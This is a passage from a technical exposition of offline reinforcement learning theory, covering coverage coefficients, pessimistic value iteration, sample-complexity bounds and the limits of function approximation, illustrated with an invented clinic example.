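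Sometimes a better log would solve the problem. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) defines coverability as the smallest all-policy coefficient, measured at each step, that any data distribution could achieve. In the chain, an attempt at any given step is about to move correctly, about to move wrongly, or already in the dead end. A log that divided its rows for each step equally among these three cases would have a coefficient of at most 3. If each of the 1,024 sequences of moves instead led to a different place, no log could have a coefficient below 1,024, because it would have to divide its rows among all those places.

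Coverability can be small even when the state space is large. Xie and colleagues give the example of a video game whose screen can show an enormous number of images, but where only a few underlying states determine what happens next. Coverability in this game depends on the number of underlying states. This is useful to someone deciding what data to collect, but a hospital that already has its log is limited to the coverage in that log.

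### Whether coverage can be checked

Counting actions in the log gives C only when there is a single decision. For a sequence of decisions, the log still gives the denominator of the ratio, but the numerator depends on which states an untested policy would reach, and that depends on unknown transition probabilities. Jiang and Xie therefore call C generally inaccessible.

The clinic can estimate those probabilities. If we take the logged share of 3.8% as exact, the earlier confidence intervals put C for always treating between 3.5 and 8.7. If the log had contained only four treated flares, three of them successful, the range would be about 33 to 240, so poor coverage makes C both large and hard to estimate.

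The problem is worse in the chain. If no logged attempt got past the eighth move, the log would contain no information about the ninth state or the correct action there.

Some substitutes for C depend only on the data. In the clinic, the smallest share gives an upper limit of 27 on C for every policy without estimating where a policy would go, but this is about five times the true C for always treating. With features, the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_D, which measures how much the log varies in its least varied direction, plays the same role. The smallest share is uncertain when it comes from only a few rows, and the analyst may not list a state that never appears in the log.

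Steier recommends estimating density ratios or ridge leverage scores before trying to improve a policy. A ridge leverage score measures how unusual a feature vector is compared with those in the log. In the dose example, it is close to 1 + (x − 1)² for a dose of x mg when the log is large. An analyst can calculate it for the new policy's action in every logged state to see where the policy would depart from the data at the next step, but not which states the policy would reach after that. If coverage looks poor, Steier advises reporting an interval for the policy's return and waiting for more data before deploying the policy.

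Published figures sometimes give a rough lower limit on the coefficient. In OVISS, the vasopressin study, the learned rule would start the drug in 87% of patients, while doctors started it in 31%, a ratio of 2.8. If the timing was similar, the coefficient must be at least about 2.8, because the largest ratio over all patient states can't be smaller than the overall ratio. The ratio could be far larger for a type of patient to whom doctors rarely gave the drug. The 87% is also based on patients whose condition reflected their doctors' earlier decisions, and patients treated under the learned rule might reach other states.

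Benchmark designers can vary coverage by mixing expert and less competent behaviour in the data, as in the 2020 D4RL collection. Rashidinejad and colleagues reported in 2021 that methods staying near the behaviour policy did better on nearly expert data, while methods that learn a model of the environment did better on randomly collected data. The composition of a dataset is therefore informative, but it doesn't give a value of C for the policy an algorithm eventually chooses.

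### Systems that run indefinitely

Discounting limits how far ahead the data have to reach. A cooling controller that runs all year has no natural horizon, and its operator may care about the long-run average reward per step instead of discounted reward. The stationary distribution, which is the share of time a policy spends in each state in the long run, then replaces the discounted occupancy. It seems natural to require only that the log cover the comparator's stationary distribution, since the usual discounted conditions lead to this requirement as γ approaches 1.

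*Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (Zurek, Zamir and Chen, 2025) proves that covering only the states the comparator visits in the long run is not enough for a guarantee that depends only on properties of the comparator. Its example has a good state, with a reward of 1 per step, and a bad state, with a reward of 0. In each state the policy can stay or try to leave. An attempt to leave succeeds with probability 1/m in the good state and 1/T in the bad one. The optimal policy stays in the good state and tries to leave the bad one, so in the long run it spends all its time in the good state.

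Suppose m is a million, T is 100, and the log contains a million rows for each action in the good state and 100 for each in the bad one. About 13% of such logs show no change of state. The two actions then look identical, and an algorithm that picks at random in each state has a one-in-four chance of choosing the action that can leave the good state and the one that stays in the bad state. This policy eventually gets stuck in the bad state, so its long-run average reward is 0 instead of 1. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a start in the good state, the same policy would lose only about 0.01 of a possible return of 100.

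A larger log of the good state doesn't solve the problem in general, because for any log size m there is an environment with a correspondingly rarer slip. The log also has to include examples of how to recover. In the cooling case, it needs examples of cooling an overheated rack, even though a good controller rarely lets one overheat.

Zurek and colleagues also prove that a limited amount of such data is enough. For every state, including those the comparator leaves for good, the log must contain the comparator's action a number of times that grows with T_hit². T_hit, which is 100 in the example, is the expected time the comparator takes to reach a suitably chosen central state from the worst starting point. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the required number doesn't increase as the rest of the log grows. If the log meets this requirement, the gap in average reward shrinks in proportion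 to 1/√m, where m is the effective amount of data from the comparator's stationary distribution.

The theorem leaves its constants unspecified. With all of them set to 1 and a failure probability of 5%, it requires about 3 million rows from the bad state in the example and guarantees a gap of at most about 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 1. In this environment, 500 attempts to leave the bad state would almost certainly be enough, since the chance that all of them fail is under 1%. Zurek and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a number of rows proportional to T_hit can be too few, so the true requirement lies between T_hit and T_hit².

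Zurek and colleagues' result applies to finite state spaces with known rewards and independent rows. Unlike earlier algorithms for average reward, theirs doesn't need a coverage coefficient as an input. Earlier guarantees required coverage only of the stationary distribution, but their bounds also depended on a quantity such as the longest mixing time of any policy (the time a policy takes to settle into its long-run behaviour). In the hard examples this quantity grows with m and makes those bounds vacuous. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that data from every state may be hard to obtain, and suggest looking for other information that could replace it.

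## Pessimism and the gap to the best covered policy

Single-policy coverage is enough only if the algorithm penalizes actions that are rare in the data. Suppose one treatment succeeded in 600 of 1,000 patients, and another succeeded in both of the patients who received it. An algorithm that picks the highest average would choose the second treatment on the basis of two patients.

A pessimistic algorithm compares lower confidence bounds instead. The version that Rashidinejad and colleagues analyse subtracts a penalty from each average:

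b(a) = √( ln(2|A|/δ) / (2N(a)) )

Here |A| is the number of actions and N(a) is the number of rows with action a. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, every average is within its penalty of its action's true mean with probability at least 1-δ. For δ = 0.05, the penalties are about 0.05 and 1.05, so the lower bounds are about 0.55 and -0.05, and the algorithm picks the first treatment.

If every average is within its penalty of the true mean, the chosen action's true mean is at least its lower bound. That is at least the lower bound of any other action a, which is at least a's true mean minus 2b(a). The loss against a is therefore at most 2b(a), however little data the log contains on the remaining actions. The loss against the first treatment is at most 0.09. The bound against the second is 2.1, which is vacuous because success rates can't differ by more than 1. If the second treatment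 works 90% of the time, the algorithm loses 0.3 and the theorem still holds.

A larger log doesn't necessarily help an algorithm that picks the action with the highest average reward. For any log size of at least 500 rows, Rashidinejad and colleagues construct a problem in which the best action makes up at least 91% of the log, yet this algorithm has an expected loss of almost 0.3. The loss comes from picking rarely tried actions that happened to do well. Jin, Yang and Wang (*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, 2020) call this spurious correlation, because the choice and the errors in the estimates depend on the same data.

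Pessimism isn't always the best way to use a log. If the better of two actions makes up two thirds of 100 rows, picking the most frequent action has an expected loss below 0.003, while the general guarantee for the lower-bound rule only bounds the loss at 0.51. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no penalty setting gives the lower-bound rule the best rate both in cases like this and when C* is large. But picking the most frequent action can fail completely once C* exceeds 2, and an analyst rarely knows C*.

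### Pessimistic value iteration

With a sequence of decisions, the algorithm must also allow for doubts about later states. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study a procedure for finite state spaces with known rewards:

1. Count how often each state-action pair appears in the log and how often each next state follows it.
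2. Set the value V(s) of every state to 0.
3. For every pair, compute Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (average of V over the logged next states) - b(s, a), and replace a negative result with 0.
4. Set V(s) to the highest Q(s, a) in each state, and repeat step 3 until the values settle.
5. In each state, choose the action with the highest Q(s, a).

Each round multiplies the remaining error by γ. With γ = 0.95 and a million rows, about 330 rounds bring the values within a millionth of their limit. An action that never appears in the log gets the largest penalty, so its value is 0. Because the penalties enter V, an action also loses value if it leads to states where every action is uncertain.

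A penalty that is too large can leave the algorithm with no basis for choosing between actions. The invented clinic's log has 1,000 rows, with 624 weeks under control, 338 untreated flares and 38 treated ones. A simple penalty that allows for next-state values anywhere between 0 and 10 comes to 0.56 for a week under control, 0.76 for waiting during a flare and 2.26 for treating one. Waiting and treating then both end up with a value of 0.

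However, the values of the clinic's two states differ by only about 1.4 in the final solution. An error in the estimated chance of recovery changes the expected next value by only that error times this difference. A penalty based on the difference is 0.08 for a week under control, 0.10 for waiting and 0.31 for treating. With these penalties, the algorithm gives treating a value of 6.64 and waiting 6.24, so it chooses treating.

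### Why only the comparator's path matters

Jin and colleagues prove their theorem for tasks with a fixed number of steps, but the same argument works with discounting. Write Q̂ and V̂ for the final values and π̂ for the learned policy. Assume that each penalty is at least as large as the error in the estimate of r + γE[V̂(s′)], and define

Δ(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V̂(s′)] - Q̂(s, a)

The algorithm subtracted b from an estimate that was at most b too high or too low. Δ is therefore never negative and never more than 2b. (Replacing negative values with 0 doesn't change this, because true values are never negative.)

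The telescoping identity from the earlier proof now applies twice. Under the learned policy,

J(π̂) - V̂(start) = 1/(1-γ) × (average of Δ under π̂) ≥ 0

so V̂(start) is a lower bound on the learned policy's return. For a comparator π, V̂ in each state is at least the Q̂ of whatever action π takes there, which gives

J(π) - V̂(start) ≤ 1/(1-γ) × (average of Δ under π) ≤ 2/(1-γ) × (average of b under π)

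Subtracting the first line from the second leaves

J(π) - J(π̂) ≤ 2/(1-γ) × (average of b under π)

The bound no longer depends on which states the learned policy visits. The policy could visit poorly covered states, but only if the algorithm valued them highly despite the penalty, and in that case their true value is at least as high as the penalized estimate.

In the clinic, the smaller penalties average 0.125 under the policy of always treating, so the gap is at most 2.5. With the simple penalties, the bound is 18, on a scale that ends at 10. The clinic can't calculate either bound on the gap exactly, because the average penalty depends on how often always treating would lead to each state. It can calculate the lower bound on the return, which is 6.64.

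Jin and colleagues' theorem requires no coverage assumption, because poor coverage only makes the penalties larger. It also allows the data collector to have changed policy during collection, as long as each outcome depended only on the current state and action.

### From the fifth power of the horizon to the third

To turn penalties into a sample size, suppose b is about Vmax/√N(s, a), ignoring logarithms. A pair that the comparator visits a share d^π of the time fills at least d^π/C* of the log. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average penalty is then at most Vmax√(SC*/N) for a comparator that always takes the same action in a given state. Multiplying by 2/(1-γ) and solving for N gives a requirement proportional to

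S C* / ((1-γ)⁴ ε²)

The 2021 theorem of Rashidinejad and colleagues has a fifth power of the horizon instead of a fourth. Their algorithm uses a fresh batch of data in every round, which makes the estimates independent of the previous round's values but leaves each round with only a fraction of the data. Li and colleagues use all the rows in every round. They handle the resulting dependence with a leave-one-out argument, which compares the algorithm's values with values that don't depend on the rows from one state.

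A better penalty removes another power. Instead of Vmax, the main term of Li and colleagues' penalty contains the standard deviation of the next state's value, as in Bernstein's inequality. A patient's prospects can't swing across the whole scale every week, because the swings have to add up to a return between 0 and Vmax. Along a policy's path, the variance of its value function averages at most 2/(γ²(1-γ)). When γ = 0.99 this is 204, although the variance at a single step could be as high as 2,500. The requirement therefore falls to

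S C* / ((1-γ)³ ε²)

The table applies the formulas, without their constants or logarithms, to a problem with 100 states, C* = 10, γ = 0.95 and a gap of 1 on a scale of 0 to 20. The middle row is for a method by Yan and others that updates its value estimates from individual rows of data without first estimating transition probabilities.

| Method | Formula | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Rashidinejad and colleagues | SC*/((1-γ)⁵ε²) | 3.2 billion |
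| Variance-reduced Q-learning | SC*/((1-γ)³ε²) + SC*/((1-γ)⁴ε) | 168 million |
| Li and colleagues | SC*/((1-γ)³ε²) | 8 million |

Variance-reduced Q-learning also achieves the third power, but only for gaps below 0.05, which take more than 3.2 billion transitions. For tasks with H steps, Li and colleagues put the sample-size threshold of PEVI-Adv, a 2021 method by Xie and others, at H⁹SC*, which is 512 trillion for 20 steps and the same S and C*. Li and colleagues' own result has no such threshold.

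The discounted theorem assumes independent rows. For data made up of whole trajectories of H steps, Li and colleagues split the data in half, use one half to decide how many rows to keep for each state and step, and draw that many at random from the other half. The rows they keep are then almost independent, but the method discards at least half of the data.

### What minimax optimality means

Li and colleagues also prove that the third power is unavoidable. If the log is smaller than a constant times SC*/((1-γ)³ε²), there are two MDPs such that any algorithm misses the target on at least one of them with probability at least 1/8. They state both results with a slightly smaller coefficient than C*, one that caps the comparator's share of each pair at 1/S. An algorithm is called minimax optimal if its worst-case requirement matches such a limit, and here the match is only up to constants and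 logarithms.

The proof uses a constant of about 3 million, which Li and colleagues describe as conservative. Including this constant and the logarithm, with a failure probability of 5%, raises the requirement in the example from 8 million transitions to about 1.1 quadrillion. The constant in the lower limit is 1/25,088, and when γ = 0.95 the limit applies only to gaps of up to 0.48. For a gap of 0.4, the two theorems together show that the worst-case requirement is between 2,000 transitions and 7 quadrillion.

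The minimax lower bound comes from MDPs built to be hard, so a particular problem may need less data. The bound also applies only to expected return. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) replaces the expectation with a risk measure that gives bad outcomes extra weight, set by a parameter β. Its lower bound grows exponentially in |β|/(1-γ). With β = 1 and the other settings as before, the formula gives almost 10 trillion transitions instead of 8 million.

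### Large state spaces

Counting rows doesn't work if every patient's readings are slightly different, because N(s, a) is then nearly always 0 or 1. When the values are linear in a feature vector φ, Jin and colleagues use the penalty β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where β is a scaling factor (unrelated to the risk parameter above) and Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the log. In the earlier dosing example, where half the patients received nothing and half received 2 mg, the log contains neither 1 mg nor 4 mg, but the penalty is finite for both and about 3.2 times as large for 4 mg.

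For more general function classes, it is hard to find a penalty that is valid at every state-action pair and still small. *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) avoids such penalties. Its algorithm keeps only the value functions with a small Bellman error on the data. It scores each policy by the lowest return that these functions predict, which is the lower end of the interval described earlier, and chooses the policy with the highest score.

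Suppose again that the clinic's log contains only four treated flares, three of them successful. The value functions that fit the log predict returns between 0.4 and 8.7 for always treating, and between about 4.5 and 7.1 for always waiting. The algorithm compares the lowest predictions, 0.4 and 4.5, and chooses always waiting.

The proof follows the same pattern as before. The true value function of each policy is among those that remain, so no policy's score exceeds its return. The comparator's score can't be far below its return either, because a function with a small Bellman error on the data has a small prediction error under any policy that the data cover. The gap is therefore at most

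c × Vmax/(1-γ) × √(C ln(|F||Π|/δ) / n)

where C is the coefficient of the comparator alone. In the earlier example with γ = 0.99, choosing the highest estimate among a million policies took about 1.2 billion transitions, and all of those policies needed a coefficient of at most 10. With c again set to 1, this formula gives about 306 million, and only the comparator needs good coverage. But searching every combination of policy and value function is impractical for large classes, and the proof assumes Bellman completeness.

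### Bounds that shrink on easy problems

In practice, offline algorithms often do far better than worst-case bounds would suggest, as Yin and Wang (2021) note in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*. Their own bound depends on the particular problem. For n logged episodes of H steps, its main term is

Σ d^π*(s, a) × √( Var(s, a) / (n d^D(s, a)) )

summed over all steps and pairs, where π* is the optimal policy and Var(s, a) is the variance of the reward plus the optimal value of the next state. No single largest ratio appears, so a badly covered pair does little harm if the optimal policy rarely visits it or its outcome is predictable. They also prove a nearly matching lower limit for each individual problem, which is much stronger than a limit for the worst case.

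For the clinic, the discounted version of this term is 0.23 with 1,000 rows, ignoring constants and logarithms. Using Vmax instead of the standard deviation would give 5.9. When every action has a deterministic outcome, the main term is zero and the error falls in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n.

Besides the main term, the penalty in Yin and Wang's algorithm includes 14H ln(HSA/δ)/n(s, a), where A is the number of actions and n(s, a) is the number of rows for a pair at a given step. With two states, two actions, ten steps and 38 rows for the pair, this term alone is about 25, while the largest possible value is 10. Reducing it to 0.1 would take over 9,000 rows for that pair. Variance-dependent bounds are therefore most useful for large logs.

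A problem can also be easy because one action is clearly the best. With the lower-bound rule for a single decision, the loss is at most 2b, where b is computed for the best action. If every other action is worse by at least 0.2 and 2b is below 0.2, the rule must choose the best action, so its loss is 0. For two actions and δ = 0.05, 2b falls below 0.2 with about 220 rows for the best action. A worst-case bound shrinks as 1/√N but never reaches 0.

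The same reasoning applies to the clinic, where the only other fixed choice in a flare is to wait, which lowers the return by 2.04. The bound of 2.5 is slightly too high to rule out a policy that waits, but about 1,500 rows in the same proportions would bring it below 2.04 and guarantee the optimal policy. An analyst who doesn't know the difference in return between the options can't tell in advance how many rows this will take.

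### Fast rates under KL regularisation

Recent work obtains faster rates by changing the objective. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. In KL-regularised learning, the algorithm subtracts (1/η) ln(π(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)) from the reward at each step, which discourages it from moving far from a reference policy π_ref. The smaller η is, the stronger the pull. The best policy for this objective is

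π*(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) × exp(η Q*(s, a))

This policy changes smoothly with the value estimates. If every estimated reward in a single decision is within e of the truth, the loss in the regularised objective is at most ηe²/2. Without regularisation the loss can reach 2e, because a tiny error can switch the choice from one action to another. Estimation errors shrink as 1/√n, so the bound on the regularised loss shrinks as 1/n, and the data needed for a gap of ε grow as 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

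*Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026) extends such results to Q-learning over H steps. It proves a 1/ε rate even without pessimism, but the bound then contains a factor of exp(ηH(H+1)), which is about 6 × 10⁴⁷ for η = 1 and ten steps. Pessimism removes the exponential factor, and the required sample size is then proportional to ηH⁷SAC/ε.

For realistic gaps, the fast rate still requires more data than the ordinary H⁴SC/ε² from Li and colleagues. If we ignore constants and logarithms and use the same C in both, it requires less only when ε is below 1/(ηAH³). With ten steps, ten actions and η = 1, that means a gap below 0.0001 on a scale of 0 to 10.

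The regularised gap also measures something different from the gap in ordinary return. In a discounted version of the clinic, with its current practice as the reference and η = 1, the best regularised policy treats only 21% of flares. Its ordinary return is 6.57, so a policy with a regularised gap of zero would still have a return 1.34 below that of always treating. With η = 10, the best regularised policy treats 98% of flares and has a return of 7.89, but both bounds grow with η.

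Hao and colleagues explain why coverage is automatically finite when the reference policy also produced the data. The formula for π* multiplies each reference probability by a positive number, so π* can take exactly the actions that the reference policy can take. The reference policy can therefore reach every state that π* can reach, and no ratio has a zero denominator.

The ratio can be finite but still large. For a single decision with rewards between 0 and 1, it can approach e^η, about 22,000 when η = 10. An action with a tiny probability may also be missing from an actual log. If the reference is instead a written guideline that allows a drug the hospital has never used, π* prescribes that drug at least occasionally, so C is infinite. If the reference policy never uses the drug, neither does π*, and C is finite only because the objective rules the drug out.

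### When the best covered policy is a poor one

The proof of the gap bound works for every comparator at once, so it guarantees that

J(π̂) ≥ max over π of [ J(π) - 2/(1-γ) × (average of b under π) ]

A policy with a high return raises this guarantee only if the log covers it well. The "best covered policy" is the one that best balances return and penalty, and it may be far from optimal.

Suppose the clinic had treated only one flare in a hundred, and its 1,000 rows included four treated flares, three of them successful. Pessimistic value iteration would then choose the policy of always waiting, which has a return of 5.87. That is only 0.04 less than the return of the clinic's current practice, which the log covers almost perfectly, but 2.04 less than the return of always treating. An algorithm without pessimism would have correctly chosen treatment.

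With 2,500 rows in the same proportions, including ten treated flares of which eight cleared up, pessimistic value iteration would choose treatment instead of waiting. If the clinic had never treated a flare, the algorithm would keep choosing to wait no matter how large the log became, and its gap to the best policy that the log covers would be zero.

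## What must be assumed about the value functions

The invented clinic has two states, so its analyst can count outcomes in each. Dividing each of the 14 variables in OVISS into ten ranges would give 10¹⁴ states, and with only 14,453 patients, most states would have no data. The algorithm therefore has to pick its value function from a class F, such as weighted sums of features or neural networks of a given size, in which data about one state also affect the predictions for others.

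A function class is realizable if it contains the true value function. In supervised learning, the corresponding condition is enough to learn from a reasonable amount of data if the class isn't too complex. In offline reinforcement learning, realizability often isn't enough, even for a very small class.

### Divergence with unlimited data

Fitted Q-evaluation starts with any function f in F. In each round it computes the target r + γf(s′) for every row and fits a new f to these targets by least squares. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed in 1996 that the procedure can diverge. Jiang and Xie stress that this can happen even with infinite data, exact fitting and a realizable class with a single parameter.

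A standard version of the example has two states. State 1 always leads to state 2, and state 2 leads back to itself. Every reward is 0, so the true values are 0. The class contains the functions that assign θ to state 1 and 2θ to state 2, so it includes the true value function, at θ = 0.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and half of the rows come from each state. The next state is always state 2, so the target is 0.9 × 2θ = 1.8θ in both states. Only the zero function in the class has the same value in both states, so least squares cannot fit both targets exactly unless θ = 0. The best fit has a new parameter of 1.08θ. Starting from 1, the parameter reaches about 47 after 50 rounds and 2,200 after 100.

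The problem arises despite good coverage. A policy that starts in state 1 spends 10% of its discounted time there and 90% in state 2, so the largest density ratio is only 1.8. Jiang and Xie trace the problem to a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. The exact Bellman update shrinks the largest difference between two functions. For a linear class, least squares never increases their average squared difference on the log, but it can increase their largest difference. In this example, the parameter would shrink towards 0 if less than a third of the rows came from state 1.

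LSTDQ solves directly, without rounds, for a parameter that the update leaves unchanged. Here the equation is θ = 1.08θ, and its only solution, 0, is correct. But if γ were 5/6, the equation would become θ = θ, which every parameter satisfies. When the discount factor is close to 5/6, small sampling errors can change the solution a great deal. Jiang and Xie write that theorists understand this kind of condition poorly when the data come from a different policy.

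### One next state per row

Another way to avoid the rounds is to search for the function with the smallest Bellman error. This works in the two-state example because nothing there is random, but random transitions create the double-sampling problem.

Suppose a new patient goes into remission or relapse with equal probability after the first week and stays there. The reward is 1 for each week in remission and 0 for every other week. With γ = 0.9, the true values are 4.5 for a new patient, 10 in remission and 0 in relapse. Each of the three states accounts for a third of the rows in the log. The function class contains the true value function and a constant function that assigns 5 to every state.

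The naive method averages the squared difference between f(s) and r + γf(s′) over all rows. For the flat function, the difference is 0.5 or -0.5 in every row, so the average is 0.25. The true function has no error in remission or relapse, but in each new patient's row f(s) is 4.5 and r + γf(s′) is either 9 or 0. The squared difference in those rows is always 20.25, which makes the average over the whole log 6.75. The naive method therefore chooses the flat function, however large the log is.

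In 1995 Baird proposed drawing two independent next states from the same state and action and multiplying the two differences. For the true function, the product is 20.25 half the time and -20.25 the other half, so it averages 0, as it should. This is possible with a simulator but not with patient records, which contain only the one next state that followed each action.

The 2008 correction instead fits a second function g to the targets r + γf(s′) and subtracts g's squared error from f's. The average target in each state is the Bellman update of f. If g can equal this update in every state, its remaining error is only the noise in the targets, and subtracting it leaves the Bellman error of f. The class that supplies g must therefore contain the update of every candidate f. When F itself supplies g, this condition is Bellman completeness.

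The two-function class doesn't satisfy it. The flat function's update is 4.5 for a new patient, 5.5 in remission and 4.5 in relapse, and this update is not in the class. The best available fit to the flat function's targets is the flat function itself, so its corrected error is 0, the same as the true function's, and the correction can't be used to choose between them. If g could also be the missing update, the flat function's corrected error would be 0.25 and the true function would be selected.

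### Why a larger class can be worse

The true function is its own Bellman update, so a class containing only that function is complete. Adding the flat function breaks completeness because its update is not in the class. Adding that update doesn't restore completeness, because the update of the update (4.5, 5.95 and 4.05) is also missing. Each further update comes 10% closer to the true function, and it takes 44 of them to get within 0.05. Jiang and Xie describe a similar construction that starts from a list of candidate MDPs, which must include the real one.

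In supervised learning, a larger class can only reduce the approximation error, which is the distance from the truth to the nearest function in the class. It can, however, increase the completeness error, which is the distance from a candidate's update to the nearest function in the class, for the worst candidate. New functions may lie closer to the existing updates, but the class must also represent the new functions' own updates. In the example, adding the second function raises the root-mean-square completeness error from 0 to 0.5. A bigger neural network may therefore have a larger completeness error, and it is also hard to choose between classes using the data.

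Completeness holds for linear classes in a linear MDP, where the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in the known features, because the Bellman update of any function is then linear too. Relying on this result replaces the assumption about value functions with one about the environment.

Pessimism weakens the completeness condition somewhat. The algorithm that scores each policy by the lowest return consistent with the data needs completeness only for the comparator policy. For other policies, realizability is enough to ensure that the score is a valid lower bound, though it may be very low.

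### Good features are not enough

In *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Jiang (2019) asked whether a better algorithm could work without completeness. They proved that efficient learning is impossible without some limit on the density ratio, and conjectured that such a limit and realizability together are still not enough. They did not prove the conjecture, showing only that two general styles of proof would not settle it.

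Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, show that offline evaluation can need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the horizon, even if the value function of every policy is linear in known features and the logged features vary sufficiently in every direction. Ordinary regression needs only a polynomial number of samples under the same assumptions.

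In a simplified version, the task has ten steps, no discounting and ten features. At each step there are ten logged states, each with a different feature equal to 1 and the others equal to 0, and one unlogged state whose features all equal 1/√10. Every state leads to the next step's unlogged state. The ten logged states at a step all have the same value, and values are linear in the features, so the unlogged state at that step is worth √10, or about 3.16, times as much as each of them. A logged state one step earlier leads to that unlogged state, so it is also worth about 3.16 times as much as a logged state at the later step.

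The logged rewards are 0 before the last step, where each is 1 or -1. The return from the first unlogged state is 1 if these last-step rewards average 0.00001, and 0 if they average 0. Telling the two averages apart takes on the order of 10 billion rows. Wang and colleagues use the term geometric error amplification for the way a small error in the average reward becomes a large error in the return. Errors cannot build up like this when there is only one step, as in supervised learning.

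However, the policy in this example spends all its time in states that don't appear in the log, so its density ratio is infinite. The example shows that variation in every feature direction can be too weak a coverage condition, but it doesn't settle the conjecture.

### Two environments with the same log

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, proved that the conjecture holds even when the density ratio is at most 16 for every policy and the class has only two functions. The class contains the true value function of every policy, which is more than the conjecture required.

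In their construction, the learner makes one choice. The safe option has a known return. The risky option leads at random to one of many intermediate states, but only to those in a hidden "reachable" set. From there the process moves to X, which earns 1 at every later step, or to Y, which earns 0. The other intermediate states lead to Z or Y, and no policy can reach them. There are two families of environments, shown here with γ = 0.9:

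| | Family 1 | Family 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are reachable | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a reachable state leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that an unreachable state leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward per step in Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Return of the risky option | 2.03 | 4.05 |
| Return of the safe option | 3.04 | 3.04 |

The log covers all the intermediate states equally but has no rows that start in Z, so it doesn't show the reward there. In both families, an eighth of the rows from intermediate states lead to X, three eighths to Z and half to Y. An algorithm can therefore use the log to tell the families apart only if some intermediate state appears in it more than once. With 10¹⁴ intermediate states, a million rows from them have about a 0.5% chance of containing the same state twice.

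The theorem shows that every algorithm needs at least a constant times S^(1/3) rows, where S is the number of states. With the constant from the proof, that is only about 2,300 rows for 10¹⁴ states. But this bound grows without limit as S increases, even though the class still has two functions and the density ratio is still at most 16. Therefore, no sample-size formula that depends only on coverage, class size, horizon and accuracy can be valid for every problem.

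A learner allowed to experiment could try the risky option a few dozen times and see how often it leads to X. An offline learner would also need only a few dozen rows if they all came from reachable states. The problem is hard because the dataset also includes states that no policy visits, which Foster and colleagues call over-coverage.

A complete class would have to contain a different function for every possible set of reachable states. With 100 intermediate states, 25 of them reachable, there are 2.4 × 10²³ such sets. The logarithm of the class size grows in proportion to the number of states S, so the bounds that rely on completeness also require more data as S grows.

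A second theorem covers logs that real policies could have produced. It replaces the unreachable states with layers of states that policies reach less and less often. The number of rows must be at least a constant times the smallest of S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32) and 2^(1/(1-γ)), where C is the limit on the density ratio. The middle term is about a million for C = 640 but only 4 for C = 64, in which case the theorem rules out almost nothing.

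### How closely ordinary problems resemble these

The hard cases depend on random transitions. Foster and colleagues point out that deterministic transitions eliminate the double-sampling problem, and that realizability with a bounded density ratio for every policy is then enough. A task with nearly predictable transitions may therefore be much easier than these results suggest.

The hidden set is also arbitrary, since nothing in a state's description shows whether the state is reachable. Patients' readings, however, usually contain some information about their prognosis, and a sensible function class would use it. A lower bound of this kind shows that certain assumptions can't support a general guarantee, but an algorithm that relies on them may still work on a particular hospital's records.

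The divergence example is harder to dismiss because it needs only two states and a slightly poor choice of feature, and because training deep networks often produces similar instability.

### Assumptions that can replace completeness

Chen and Jiang noted that even if their conjecture were true, some assumption other than completeness might be enough. One possibility is stronger coverage. A 2021 method by Xie and Jiang compares two candidate functions by grouping state-action pairs so that each function is nearly constant within a group. If values range from 0 to 10 and each function varies by at most one unit within a group, there are about 100 groups, regardless of the number of states. The method treats each group as a single state. The only assumption it makes about the value functions is realizability, but the log must contain every possible next state often enough, relative to its probability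 after any state and action. The construction with two families violates this condition because the log never starts from Z.

Another option is to supply a second class, W, of possible density ratios. Jiang and Xie describe a method that chooses the f whose largest weighted average Bellman error,

| average over the log of w(s, a) × (f(s, a) - r - γf(s′)) |,

over all w in W is smallest. The formula has no square, so random next states average out and no double-sampling correction is necessary. If W contains the true ratio d^π/d^D, the weighted average is the average Bellman error under π, which determines the error in the predicted return.

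In the remission example, the true ratios are 0.3 for a new patient and 1.35 in each of the other states. The flat function's Bellman errors are 0.5, -0.5 and 0.5, and their average, weighted by these ratios, is 0.05. Multiplying by the effective horizon of 10 gives 0.5, the amount by which the flat function's prediction of 5 exceeds the true return of 4.5. The true function scores 0, and the method selects it even though the class isn't complete.

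But someone has to choose W. In the construction with two families, the density ratio is zero on unreachable states and positive on reachable ones, so W would need a function for every possible reachable set. This moves the difficulty from the value function class to W. A 2022 method by Zhan and others requires only that the classes contain the optimal policy's density ratio and the optimal value function, but the data it needs grow as 1/ε⁶, so halving the gap ε takes 64 times as much data.

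### When the optimal values leave the choice open

Some algorithms estimate only Q*, the value function of the optimal policy, instead of evaluating every candidate policy. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, resolve an open question by proving that a complete class containing Q* is not enough if the log covers only the optimal policy. Their proof uses a class of four functions and a coverage coefficient of at most 2.

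In their example, the first action leads to one of two large groups of states, A or B, and the log doesn't label the groups. All of these states have an optimal value of 1. After group B, the action recorded in the log earns 1. After group A, one of two actions that the log never shows earns 1, and the learner would have to guess which. It should therefore aim for B. The action that leads there also has an immediate reward that is higher by Δ on average, but detecting this takes about 1/Δ² rows. The other way to find out is to wait for the same state to turn up more than once, as in the construction with two families. The full lower bound is

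(1/ε) × min(√S, 1/Δ²)

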